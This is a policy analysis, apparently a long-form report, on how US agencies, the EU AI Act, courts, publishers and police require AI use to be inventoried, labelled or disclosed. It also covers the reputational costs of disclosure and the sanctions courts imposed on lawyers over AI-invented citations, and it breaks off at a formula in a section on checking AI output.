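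An agency that labels an AI use high-impact has to test the AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and give people affected a way to appeal. If the agency does not meet these requirements and has no waiver, it must stop using the AI. Agencies therefore have an incentive to decide that a use is not high-impact.

There is some evidence that agencies have used this discretion, though to a limited extent. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that several agencies changed their inventories around the April 2026 compliance deadline, and that some removed the high-impact label. Agencies placed 110 uses in a new category for those presumed high-impact but "determined not" to be. However, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), for which Valerie Wirtschafter matched entries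 by name, found that 85% of the uses agencies had called rights- or safety-impacting in 2024 were still high-impact in 2025. Agencies downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and upgraded eight.

Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The broader 2024 test covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Wirtschafter told FedScoop that the new wording is "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, would ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, because that is much easier to tell.

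Friedler's version would also reduce the inconsistency that Wirtschafter found. Immigration and Customs Enforcement marked uses as not high-impact when the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, marked such uses as high-impact while noting that the output was not the sole basis. Two Justice Department offices appear to have listed the same tool, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend and has helped determine who is eligible for early release, but only one office called it high-impact.

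The drawback of Friedler's test is that it would cover many AI drafts and summaries. An AI summary that an official reads before deciding is part of the decision process, even if the official then reads the whole file. Agencies would have to test and monitor far more uses, or OMB would have to lighten the requirements for the less serious ones.

### The same summary, classified two ways

For drafts and summaries, the classification can depend on how officials use the AI's output. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026), the director of the Office of Personnel Management, explains how the office would apply OMB's test to hiring. In one example, an AI program summarizes an applicant's documents and compares them with the minimum qualifications. If an official independently reviews the documents and decides on that basis, the summary is generally not a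 principal basis for the decision. If officials "in practice ratify AI outputs", the summary is a principal basis, and the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

This distinction is sensible and serves the rule's purpose better than exempting every process that involves a human. It is also hard for a central office to apply, because one official can use a program as a guide to the file while another uses the same button as a substitute for reading it. To tell the two uses apart, the agency would have to know how carefully each official reads the file.

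To find out, Kupor recommends that the summary identify the documents it relies on, that the agency check samples for accuracy, and that the official be required in some uses to put their own conclusion in the file. He also expects that the official "would reach the same result" from the source documents alone, which is close to the test for consequential use. A written conclusion cannot prove that, because an official who agrees with a summary after a quick look at the file may write the same sentence as one who spent an hour on it. The doctors in Biro's simulation missed two-thirds of the errors in drafts they had reviewed.

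### When nobody notices

An agency can classify only the uses it knows about. Suppose a loan officer uses Copilot to summarize long policy reports, and the agency answers yes to that item on the collective form. Months later, the officer starts deciding loan applications from Copilot's summaries without opening the files. The summaries are now arguably the principal basis for decisions about credit, so the use needs its own entry and the safeguards required for high-impact uses.

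Nothing in this sequence would alert the chief AI officer, because the agency has bought no new software and its answer on the collective form is still yes. Unless the loan officer or a colleague recognizes the change and reports it, nobody tests the summaries for missing information or assesses their effect on applicants. An applicant may still have the ordinary right to appeal, but will probably not know that a summary was involved.

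OMB's April 2025 memorandum counts a risk as a risk from AI whether or not decision-makers know how much AI influenced their decision. It also makes each chief AI officer responsible for a process to identify high-impact uses, but an officer who relies on staff reports will learn only about AI influence that staff have noticed.

Auditors sometimes find AI uses that an agency left out of its inventory. In September 2026, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) described an unlisted pilot program to detect fraud in pandemic loans, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general considered the program high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent and fraud detection is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact.

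FedScoop connects the pilot with a $300,000 contract that the agency signed with Palantir, a data analysis company, in January 2026. If that is the right contract, the pilot began around the time the inventory was due, which might explain its absence from the inventory but would not explain the disagreement over its impact. The SBA has since agreed to collect AI uses from across the agency and to improve how it identifies high-impact ones.

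This case was also much easier to trace than the loan officer's. A pilot with a contract and a budget leaves documents for an auditor to find, but a change in how one employee uses a summary button may leave none. Guidance from the National Archives could make such changes even harder to trace. Will (2026) reports in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that AI used for "personal convenience" is exempt from record-keeping rules. If an agency applied that category to summaries that officials read before making a decision, an auditor might have nothing to examine.

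### What the 3,611 use cases count

The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 use cases, of which agencies classified 445 as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of those, nearly half, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). One of the department's high-impact uses is "Summarization of Clinical Data", so one agency can list a summarization feature as a line on its collective form while another reports the same kind of feature as a high-impact use.

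Reports differ on how much the inventory has grown since 2024. GovExec reports growth of 105%, from 1,757, and counts 56 agencies, while Brookings reports 69% and counts 41. Growth of 69% implies a 2024 total of about 2,130, so GovExec probably started from an earlier, less complete version of that year's list. Its higher agency count may include some that submitted only a collective form.

Even the lower growth figure overstates the spread of AI. NASA's reported use cases rose from 18 to 425. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the rise came from a change in reporting, mainly the inclusion of research projects, and not from any major change in actual use. NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the government's increase, and without it the total would have grown by about half.

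Many entries also describe AI that is not in regular use. About 9% of the uses are retired. Where agencies gave the stage of development, nearly 60% were pilots or had not started. That leaves roughly three in ten in full operation.

A use case is defined by its purpose, so counting use cases doesn't show how many decisions the AI affects. An agency that uses a single model to score two million benefit applications a year would have one use case, while an agency that runs 20 small trials, each on 50 old documents, would have 20.

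The form for individual entries has no field for the number of users, cases or people affected. It has up to 23 general fields, on subjects such as the vendor, the expected benefits and whether the code is public, and nine more for high-impact uses in full operation. The collective form for routine uses, however, has a column for the number of licenses or users. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* links to a separate spreadsheet with estimates of these numbers. The public can therefore get a rough idea of how many people at an agency have access to a drafting tool, but not of how many veterans a high-impact model affects.

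Agencies also divide their work into use cases differently. Wirtschafter found that some agencies listed statistical programming languages as separate uses, occasionally more than once, while others left them out. GovExec counted 102 individual entries that use a version of Copilot. Another agency might report the same kind of use only on the collective form, where it would not count toward the 3,611.

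The number of entries greatly understates the scale of routine use. Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, said that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had each made at least one major chatbot available to 10,000 or more employees in 2025. A collective form could record these deployments in a few rows.

### Accuracy since 2023

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) was the first broad check of the inventories. Of 23 major civilian agencies, 20 had together listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI for fiscal year 2022. Five of the 20 inventories were comprehensive. The other 15 had missing or inaccurate information, and two included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. GAO recommended that 15 agencies correct their inventories, and all 15 recommendations were still open in its 2024 progress notes.

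Coverage has improved since then. Wirtschafter counts 21 agencies in the 2023 inventory and 41 in the 2025 one, and OMB now publishes the entries together in a single file. The quality of the entries has improved less, and the gaps are worst for high-impact uses. More than 85% of the high-impact uses in full operation lack some of the required information on how the agency manages the risks. This count includes uses whose safeguards the agency describes as "in process". An agency that leaves a field empty may still have tested the system, but the public cannot tell whether it did.

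GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports errors in the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) inventory that a check of the published spreadsheet would miss. Auditors compared the agency's internal inventory, which had 126 active uses in June 2025, with other documents and interviewed the staff responsible. More than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the use would benefit the agency. The inventory also omitted several AI tools that officials said they had contracted for to help build criminal cases.

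AI uses that reached the IRS inventory were often added late. The IRS began work in November 2022 on AI to identify employees and other users of its systems who might be a security threat, but did not add it to the inventory until June 2025. Another 43 uses had begun before August 2022 but were not in the internal inventory until 2023 or later. Officials blamed changing requirements and the time it took to explain them to staff. Some of the inventory's growth, from 10 uses in 2022 to 126, therefore came from adding older projects.

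In December 2024 the IRS had 107 AI uses in its internal inventory but only 49 in its public one. Agencies can withhold sensitive uses and some research, and they have good reason not to disclose a tool for detecting insider threats. Readers therefore cannot conclude that an agency has no such use because the public inventory doesn't list one.

An agency can also fail to report for years with few consequences, as the SBA did. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the agency published no inventory from 2021 to 2024 and that its first, in March 2026, listed seven uses, all in early development. GAO recommended that the agency set up procedures for meeting the reporting requirements.

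### Registers in California, the Netherlands and Britain

A broader definition of the systems to be reported does not guarantee a more complete inventory. A 2023 California law, for example, required an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems, including those that only assist a human decision. The state's Department of Technology asked nearly 200 state bodies, and none reported having any such systems.

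The news organization CalMatters questioned that result in 2025, noting that the state prison system uses scores that predict reoffending. It also noted that during the pandemic the unemployment agency used a commercial fraud-scoring tool and stopped payments on 1.1 million claims, about 600,000 of which later proved legitimate. The unemployment example predated the inventory, but the prison scores are hard to reconcile with a total of zero. The law's definition is close to the one Friedler prefers, so changing the federal test would achieve little if agencies still classified themselves and nobody checked.

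The Dutch government has a public register of algorithms, which covers simpler software as well as AI. In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit published a survey in which 70 government organizations reported 433 AI systems. Only 5% of these systems were in the public register. Publication was largely voluntary at the time, and some of the systems were still experiments, but the comparison is useful because the auditors asked the organizations directly about their AI systems, whether or not they had published them.

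Britain asks for longer descriptions of fewer tools. Its transparency records cover algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or interact directly with the public, which leaves out most office drafting and summarizing. The government made the records mandatory for central departments, yet Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 on the public website in January 2025. Britain and the Netherlands have published more entries since these counts. Neither figure can be compared with the American 3,611, because the three governments count different things.

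### Is collective reporting a good idea?

Listing every routine use separately would take a lot of work and make the inventory harder to read. If each of the 41 agencies listed all 20 common uses once, they would add 820 entries. If ten offices at each agency did so separately, they would add 8,200, and the share of high-impact uses would fall from 12% to less than 4%. Staff would have to complete up to 23 fields for each entry, mostly to repeat the same routine uses, such as editing emails with Copilot.

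Officials' time would be better spent filling existing gaps in agencies' reporting than documenting a travel booking feature. Agencies have not supplied all the required risk information for most of their high-impact uses in operation, and the IRS left out tools for criminal cases. Collective reporting also suits small agencies. The 11 in the 2025 inventory submitted only 60 individual uses between them, and for a body like the trade commission, anything longer than a one-page form may not be worthwhile.

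The case against collective reporting is that OMB's list groups uses by activity, while the harm depends on the decision each use affects. Drafting, summarizing and email sorting are on the list because they are common, but they can also influence a decision without anyone recognizing it. An email filter that harmlessly moves newsletters to the bottom of the inbox could also delay a complaint about an unsafe workplace, and both uses fit the description "prioritizing and categorizing incoming emails".

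OMB requires agencies to list such a use individually if it is high-impact. This works well for uses whose effects are obvious from the start, such as summarizing a patient's medical history. It works less well for the loan officer, because the agency doesn't have to list the use separately until somebody notices that the summary now decides cases.

On balance, collective reporting is right for most of the 20 uses and too coarse for a few. Phone unlocking and map routes don't need more detail. For first drafts, report summaries and email sorting, OMB could add one column to the form asking which decisions about people or companies the output is used in. The trade commission could then write "none" or "import investigations", and an auditor would know which decisions to examine. An office might still answer wrongly, but it would have to consider how the output is used, which a yes-or-no answer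 about summaries does not require.

The 2025 instructions appear to be the latest OMB has published for the inventory. The changes in 2026 came through other documents, such as Kupor's memorandum on hiring, which concerns how agencies classify a use and does not change the collective form.

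## Rules that require people to disclose AI use

An inventory would miss a loan officer who starts deciding applications from AI summaries, but a disclosure rule could reveal this use because the officer is asked directly. The resulting record will be accurate only if the officer recognizes the use as AI, the rule covers it, the officer has less to lose by reporting it than by staying silent, and someone can check.

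Losses at each step multiply. Suppose an office produces 1,000 documents with some help from AI. Staff recognize the AI in 700 of them, the rule covers half of those, and staff report 40% of what it covers. The record would then contain 140 documents. If all staff were honest, it would contain 350. Checking affects how many people report, and without it nobody would know that the other 860 documents are missing.

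### Recognizing the use

A receptionist who thinks her autocomplete is a fixed list of phrases can sincerely sign a statement that she used no AI. The threat of a fine won't change her answer, because she isn't hiding anything. Training might, but the EU relaxed its rule on training in July. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, used to require organizations to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act to require only that they take measures to support that understanding.

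The best objection is that users don't need to recognize AI output themselves if the vendor labels it. Article 50 of the AI Act works partly this way. It requires providers, the companies that sell AI systems under their own names, to mark generated text so that software can identify it, and to provide a way to detect it. The rule has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and older ones had until 2 December. In August, Anthropic explained how it would mark text written by its Claude models, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

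Automatic marking helps with the recognition problem but does not fully solve it. The mark can be invisible, in which case a reader has to suspect AI use and then run a detection tool. The mark is also unlikely to carry over when someone puts an AI answer in their own words. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude very short outputs, such as single words, and software that only selects or ranks existing material, so the rule does not cover some embedded features. The guidelines give no word limit for short outputs, so it is unclear whether the receptionist's suggested phrases need a mark.

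### What the EU counts as AI text

Article 50 exempts AI with "an assistive function for standard editing" and AI that does not substantially alter the user's text or its meaning. The European Commission published its interpretation on 20 July 2026, but it is not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the words mean.

Grammar suggestions, minor polishing, transcripts of conversations and AI translations need no mark. The exemption for translation is the most generous, because the model produces every word of a translation and a mistranslated condition could cause someone to lose a claim.

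A rewritten paragraph needs a mark if the changes to style, structure and meaning go beyond minor correction. This can be hard to judge. Changing "we will repair the roof" to "we aim to repair the roof" goes beyond standard editing because it weakens a promise, even though it looks like polishing. If a product makes both minor and larger changes, the exception for standard editing covers only the minor ones. The vendor then has to judge each edit separately or mark them all, which is simpler.

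AI-generated summaries also need a mark. The European Commission exempts some business software, but only if the output is strictly technical, reaches a limited group of staff and is not meant to leave the organization. A summary of a benefit claimant's file would probably not qualify. Yet the mark is of little use to the claimant, who normally sees the decision but not the summary, or to the official who requested the summary and already knows where it came from.

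A separate part of Article 50 requires deployers, the organizations that use AI, to add a visible label. For text, this applies only to material published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Internal documents and private correspondence, even when professional, do not count as published, so a landlord's letter refusing a repair needs no label. The West Midlands Police report would probably not have needed one even in an EU country, because the force wrote it for an advisory group.

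Published text also needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission says that people with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance and check the facts. A spelling check or cursory approval is not enough. The exception no longer applies if anyone uses AI to make a substantive change after the sign-off. The organization should also publish the name and contact details of whoever is responsible.

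There is a sensible reason for this exception, since a newspaper reader arguably needs an accurate article and somebody to complain to more than an account of how it was written. But competent reviewers can miss errors, as Biro's doctors did, so their review is a weaker guarantee than the exception implies. Readers also can't tell a reviewed article from one whose publisher skipped both the review and the label.

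Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

### When a summary is exempt from the high-risk rules

The AI Act has stricter requirements for high-risk systems, such as those intended to assess eligibility for public benefits, screen job applicants or help judges apply the law. Organizations that use these systems to make or assist decisions about people will have to tell those people. Article 6(3) exempts a system if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares material for an assessment. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

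The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that summarizes medical reports for a case handler, who uses the summaries as the basis for granting or denying healthcare benefits. The draft treats the software as exempt because it only summarizes and the handler "must review the relevant information in the reports before taking a decision".

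That reasoning is weak, because officials often want a summary so they do not have to read the whole file. Elsewhere in the same draft, the European Commission says software does more than a narrow procedural task if it sorts evidence into "useful" and "less useful". A summary that omits a symptom does much the same sorting, and the omission is harder to notice than a label on a document. In Rickman's comparison of care records, one model's summaries played down women's health needs through omissions and softer wording.

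In the draft's defense, it does not exempt every system that stops short of making a decision. A chatbot that answers a handler's legal questions about a particular claim is high-risk, and software that picks out the relevant legal points in a case for a judge probably is too. The exemption must be read narrowly, and authorities can fine a provider who misclassifies a system to avoid the rules. Treating every summarization tool as high-risk would also impose heavy requirements on tools that many officials use only to navigate a file.

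Classification depends on the purpose the provider intends, which is a problem because the provider settles that purpose before any official has used the product. If a European case handler later stops reading the medical reports, the provider's description of the product stays the same. Kupor's test for American hiring software is harder to apply, but it depends on the right fact, which is whether officials in practice ratify what the AI produces.

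Software that proofreads a judge's finished decision without changing its content is exempt, because it improves completed work. Software that rewrites a paragraph can be exempt for the same reason, provided the rewriting does not alter anyone's rights or legal position.

A provider that relies on the exemption in Article 6(3) has to document its reasons and register the system in a public EU database. The European Parliament and Council kept this duty in 2026 but deleted two items from the registration form: a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the list of countries where the system is available. The public will still see which condition the provider relies on, but only authorities will be able to demand the reasoning.

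The database will also list systems rather than individual uses, so a summarizing tool used in 300 benefits offices would need only one entry. An ordinary summary feature may not appear in it if the vendor never intended the feature for benefits decisions. Under Article 25, an authority that changes such a tool's purpose to a high-risk one can become subject to the provider's obligations, but as with the American loan officer, someone first has to notice that the purpose has changed.

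None of this applies in practice yet. The 2026 amendment postponed the classification rules and the main high-risk requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems intended for public authorities that are already on the market by then have until 2 August 2030. In *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the law firm Jones Day expected the final guidelines to come out before the requirements take effect. No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the medical-report example could still change.

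### Courts, a publisher and the police

Other rules differ on which uses of AI people must disclose. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of their filings or that a person had checked any AI-drafted language against print sources or a traditional legal database. Canada's Federal Court requires a declaration when a document prepared for a case contains AI-generated content. In 2024 it clarified that lawyers need not declare AI suggestions that they consider and then carry out by hand.

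Springer Nature, the publisher of *Nature*, asks authors to document their use of language models but has exempted "AI assisted copy editing". In 2025, this exemption covered changes to wording that improve the readability and style of human-written text. An author could therefore have a model reword a whole paper without declaring it, as long as the model did not create content.

California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, covers police reports written fully or partly by AI. Each report must identify every AI program used and include a statement that AI helped write it. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are correct. For as long as the agency keeps the report, it must also keep the first AI draft and a record of who used the AI and which video or audio recordings the AI drew on.

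The table applies the rules to three uses. Several answers are interpretations, because the rules do not discuss these exact cases.

| Rule | Grammar suggestion | Rewritten paragraph | Summary that the writer reads but does not copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU mark applied by the vendor | No | Yes, if the changes are more than minor | Yes, on the summary itself |
| EU label on published text | Probably not | Only if nobody has reviewed it or taken responsibility for it | No |
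| Canada's Federal Court | No | Yes, unless the lawyer makes the changes by hand | Probably not |
| Springer Nature, 2025 | No | No, if it only improves readability and style | Unclear |
| California SB 524 | Unclear | Probably yes | Probably not |

The last column is the most worrying, because most of these rules cover only the words in the final document. Only the vendor's mark clearly covers a summary that the writer does not copy, and the affected person is unlikely to see the summary that carries the mark.

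The better defense of a narrow disclosure rule is that people can follow it. A police officer knows what it means to have a program draft a report, but might not know whether "any AI that influenced this report" includes the spelling checker. A narrow rule can also be defended on the grounds that no rule can cover every influence on a writer, and that nobody expects lawyers to list the colleagues they talked to. That comparison is weaker because a colleague who summarizes a file can answer questions about it later.

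### What honesty costs

People may not disclose their AI use even when they know they have used AI and know that the rule covers it. They usually fear that others will think less of them, and experiments suggest that this fear is justified.

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, tested whether disclosing AI use lowers trust in the person who discloses it. According to Verdict, they ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. The scenarios ranged from a professor who used AI for grading to a job applicant who used it for a cover letter. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students' trust in the professor fell by 16%, investors' trust in a firm whose advertisements disclosed AI use fell by 18%, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. These figures are presumably declines in average trust ratings, not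 the percentage of people who lost trust.

Schilke and Reimann found that the penalty for disclosing AI use held whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, even though a mandatory disclosure reveals little about the person's character. The penalty was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear.

Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll found a similar penalty in four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people, reported in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025). Participants who imagined using an AI tool at work expected others to see them as lazier and less competent than if they had used another kind of tool. Other participants, who read descriptions of employees, did judge those who got help from AI more harshly. In a hiring task, participants acted as managers. Those who did not use AI themselves were less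 likely to choose a candidate who used it regularly, while those who often used AI preferred such candidates.

That last result seems to conflict with Schilke and Reimann, who found less trust even among frequent AI users, but the two teams measured different things. A manager can expect a candidate's AI skills to be useful and still trust the candidate's cover letter less after learning that the candidate used AI to help write it.

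Disclosure also reduced trust in experiments on news, although these tested a label on a text and not a colleague's admission. The Darden School of Business' *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two experiments with more than 4,000 participants, in which labeling a story "AI-generated" lowered trust by 7 to 14 percentage points. Trust fell for both true and false stories, so the label did not help readers tell them apart.

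The strongest objection to this evidence is that it mostly compares disclosure with a silence that nobody ever discovers. At work, someone may find out. Schilke and Reimann tested this too, and trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it. Whether honesty pays therefore depends on the risk of exposure. Disclosing is the cheaper choice when

d < p × (e + F)

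Here d is the loss from disclosing, p is the chance that someone exposes undisclosed use, e is the damage to the person's reputation from exposure, and F is any formal penalty for staying silent. Suppose d is 10 and e is 15. With no formal penalty, a person does better by disclosing only if the chance of exposure is above two in three. With a penalty of 85, the chance need only be above one in ten.

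The social penalty for disclosing AI use may also shrink. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* says it is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common. The rise of disclosure in mathematics is encouraging, but a mathematician who credits a model with part of a proof is in a different position from a junior employee whose manager thinks AI is for lazy people.

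### Whether anyone can check

The rules differ most in what an outsider can verify. A judge cannot easily tell whether a lawyer used a chatbot but can check whether a cited case exists, and courts have sanctioned many lawyers for citing cases that don't. The useful part of Starr's certificate was therefore the promise that a person had checked the text, because the statement that no AI was involved is much harder to test.

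SB 524 requires agencies to keep the first AI draft of a police report. A defense lawyer who obtained that draft could compare it with the signed report and see whether the officer corrected anything. Before the law, this could be impossible. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Draft One, a program that writes police reports from body-camera audio, did not save its original drafts. An agency still has to know about a tool to keep its drafts, so it would have no record if an officer pasted notes into a chatbot on a personal phone.

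Journals have less to check against. They can run a detector to estimate how much AI use goes undisclosed, and at the cancer journals most of it did, but a flag is too unreliable to prove that a particular author broke the rules. The EU's marks could eventually help journals, courts and employers, because a vendor's mark is much better evidence of AI use than a guess based on style. Finding no mark would prove little, since the writer may have retyped the text or used a model that adds none.

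A disclosure duty may still work if nobody checks most documents. Tax authorities audit only a small share of returns, and the possibility of an audit keeps many people honest. Under the same formula, if an employer compared 5% of declarations with its software logs and the costs were again 10 and 15, the formal penalty would have to exceed 185 for the duty to work, which is more than 18 times the cost of disclosing.

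Penalties that severe would fall on the receptionist who did not know that her autocomplete was AI, as well as on people who lied. An employee who cannot tell which features count as AI would be wise to declare AI use on everything, and the employer would then learn very little from the declarations.

### What an incomplete duty can still do

Defenders of disclosure rules can accept that disclosure is a poor way to count AI use and still want the rules, because a duty to disclose can set a norm, make a particular person responsible and provide grounds for a penalty.

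The evidence on whether norms get people to disclose AI use is mixed. Disclosures in engineering are concentrated at Elsevier, which asks for a separate declaration. This suggests that a direct question gets more answers than a general policy. But thousands of authors have ignored journal policies without visible consequences, and people may conclude that nobody takes the rule seriously. A norm needs some enforcement, or at least colleagues who follow it.

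Responsibility is a stronger argument for disclosure rules. An officer who signs a report under SB 524 cannot easily blame the software for a false statement in it, because the signature confirms that the officer checked the facts. This holds even if the officer does not know which program wrote which sentence. Some lawyers object to court certificates because they are already responsible for everything they file, and in 2024 a federal appeals court dropped a proposed certificate after lawyers opposed it. The lawyers are right about the law, but one who has to sign, when filing, that somebody checked the citations may check them first.

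A duty to disclose also lets an employer penalize someone for a false or missing statement about AI use, without having to show that the use broke another rule or caused harm. This is most useful where there are records to check the statement against and where the person clearly knew they were using AI.

A declaration might have helped in the West Midlands case. If the force had required the person who compiled the report of 24 October to state which AI tools had contributed to it, that person would have had to ask the colleague who ran the search. The colleague might have thought of Copilot as a search engine and said no. The false match would then have gone through anyway, but the written answer would have shown investigators whom to ask. If the colleague had said yes, someone would have had a reason to check the fixture before the advisory group met, and the force could have avoided telling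 Parliament that it did not use AI.

### If everything carries a label

A rule broad enough to cover every consequential use of AI would also cover many trivial ones. Suppose an office sends 1,000 letters. In 800 of them AI only corrected the grammar, in 50 an AI summary shaped the decision, and in the other 150 there was no AI. If all 850 letters that involved AI carry the same label, AI influenced the decision in only about 6% of the labeled letters. Most readers would soon stop paying attention to the label. The experiments suggest it would also somewhat reduce trust in the 800 letters where AI only corrected the grammar.

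This is a convincing objection to a single label for every use, and it justifies the EU's exception for grammar corrections, but it doesn't justify leaving out the 50. A sensible rule would distinguish uses by what the AI contributed. Some mathematicians already do this in their statements, separating help with the proof from help with the English. A benefits office could tell the claimant that software had summarized the medical reports, without mentioning spelling corrections.

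The claimant would then know to ask whether the official had also read the reports, a question that "AI was used in preparing this letter" would not prompt. The office could still answer wrongly, because officials can only disclose what they believe, and one who skimmed the file might honestly believe that the summary made no difference.

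## Oversight that does not depend on knowing every use

An agency can hold an official responsible for wrongly refusing a claim even if the official believes that an AI summary made no difference. A disclosure rule works only if people recognize the AI, the rule covers it, they benefit from being honest and someone can check what they report. Overseers can avoid some of these conditions by starting their checks from the finished work, the software contract, the type of decision or a random sample of cases.

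### Responsibility for the result

American courts offer the best evidence on holding people responsible for their work whatever tool they used, because lawyers keep filing briefs that cite cases invented by AI. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. The rule applies whether a false citation came from a chatbot or a careless assistant.

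For example, in *Ledoux v. Outliers, Inc* (2026), a lawsuit over dietary supplements in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, the defendants looked up the plaintiff's citations and gave the judge a table of quotations they could not find. The judge also searched for the quotations and found none of them. In the order that followed, the judge noted that the court has no formal rule against generative AI and treated the errors as a likely breach of Rule 11 "regardless of any use of generative artificial intelligence".

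A week later, the plaintiff's lawyer "vehemently" denied using AI, according to Law360's *LeDoux v. Outliers Inc et al* (2026). She eventually conceded that two AI tools had produced the false citations. If the rule had been about AI use, the court would have had to settle whether she had used AI before it could act.

The lawyer said she was unfamiliar with the tools, both well-known consumer products. In July 2026 the judge called her "blind trust in these programs" unfounded, fined her $3,000 and made her certify the citations in all her later filings in the case, according to *Federal Court*, a post on NWSidebar, the Washington State Bar Association's blog.

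### What the lawyers said they knew

In *United States v. McGee* (October 2025), a court-appointed defense lawyer cited nonexistent cases in a motion to postpone the trial. According to Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks court orders on AI, he had used Ghostwriter Legal, which he believed was a "reliable research program". He knew that tools such as ChatGPT could invent cases but evidently did not expect this one to. The judge fined him $5,000 and wrote that a lawyer is "absolutely responsible" for what he submits, according to 1819 News, an Alabama news site.

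A lawyer in another case came closer to unrecognized use. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hallucinated Citations Created When Using Generative AI* (2025), a post on a legal blog, quotes his sworn account. He did his research in a conventional legal database, then pasted parts of the brief into Microsoft's Copilot to fix the grammar and improve clumsy sentences. Copilot added two invented citations, and he did not notice. He knew that AI could invent cases, and his firm had a strict policy against using it for research or drafting, but he thought of this as editing. If a form had asked whether AI had drafted any of the brief, he could sincerely have answered no, but anyone who looked up the citations would still have found the error.

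Other lawyers said they had not known that AI could invent cases. A bankruptcy judge in Illinois called one lawyer's ignorance of this "in some sense irrelevant", because lawyers must read whatever they cite, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Any Lawyer Unaware That Generative AI Research Is Playing with Fire*. He ordered the lawyer and his firm to pay $5,500. Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs* reports that a Mississippi lawyer told the court she was "shocked" to learn that her drafting program could invent cases, and that the judge did not believe her.

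These penalties still depend on fault. Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry, so the lawyers' offense was failing to check. Another law, which lets courts charge a lawyer for wasted costs, requires at least recklessness. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Smith v. Athena Construction Group, Inc* (2025) applied that law to a lawyer whose brief cited nine cases, all wrongly. The order says only that he used an AI legal research tool. National Law Review's *More Sanctions + Inquiries Against Lawyers + Judges for Cite Hallucinations* (2025) instead lists Grammarly, ProWritingAid and a citation checker from the legal publisher Lexis. The judge did not need to decide which product was to blame, because the lawyer had checked nothing.

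Courts differ in how they treat lawyers who sign a colleague's filing without checking it. The judge in the District of Columbia took no action against the other lawyers on the brief. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five lawyers for one party had broken Rule 11 by signing filings that cited false authorities. It released one of them from further sanctions and penalized the other four according to their roles.

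In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a government lawyer's office did not know he had used AI on a brief. The lawyer, Rudy Renfer, had accidentally saved another file over his draft and used AI to catch up. He first blamed the brief's false quotations on a clerical error, and admitted using AI only when the judge questioned him about them one by one. The US attorney in charge of the office said he was hearing of the AI use for the first time. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina held that a lawyer is responsible for the authorities in a brief "regardless of how they came to appear". It publicly reprimanded Renfer, although it found his legal arguments valid. Holding people responsible for results can therefore cover AI errors that might never have changed a decision.

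### Whether sanctions deter

Sanctions have not stopped AI-invented material from appearing in court filings. A database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin held about 712 decisions on such material in late December 2025, some 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 the database listed 2,184 cases, according to the legal software vendor Vaquill AI (2026). The judge in *McGee* wrote that small fines were plainly not enough.

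Known cases could have tripled even if sanctions deter some lawyers, because lawyers may be using AI far more and opponents now know to look for false citations. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to know what share of AI-assisted briefs contain false citations, but the database counts only cases in which a court wrote about them.

The penalty can also fall on the wrong person. In August 2026 the *Ledoux* judge excluded an expert whose report cited invented articles. Without the expert, the plaintiff lacked the evidence to continue and lost the case, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026).

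### Errors that nobody can look up

False citations are unusually easy to catch. The original is in a public database, and an opponent has every reason to look. A simple formula gives the conditions under which a self-interested person would check AI output:

c < h × q × L

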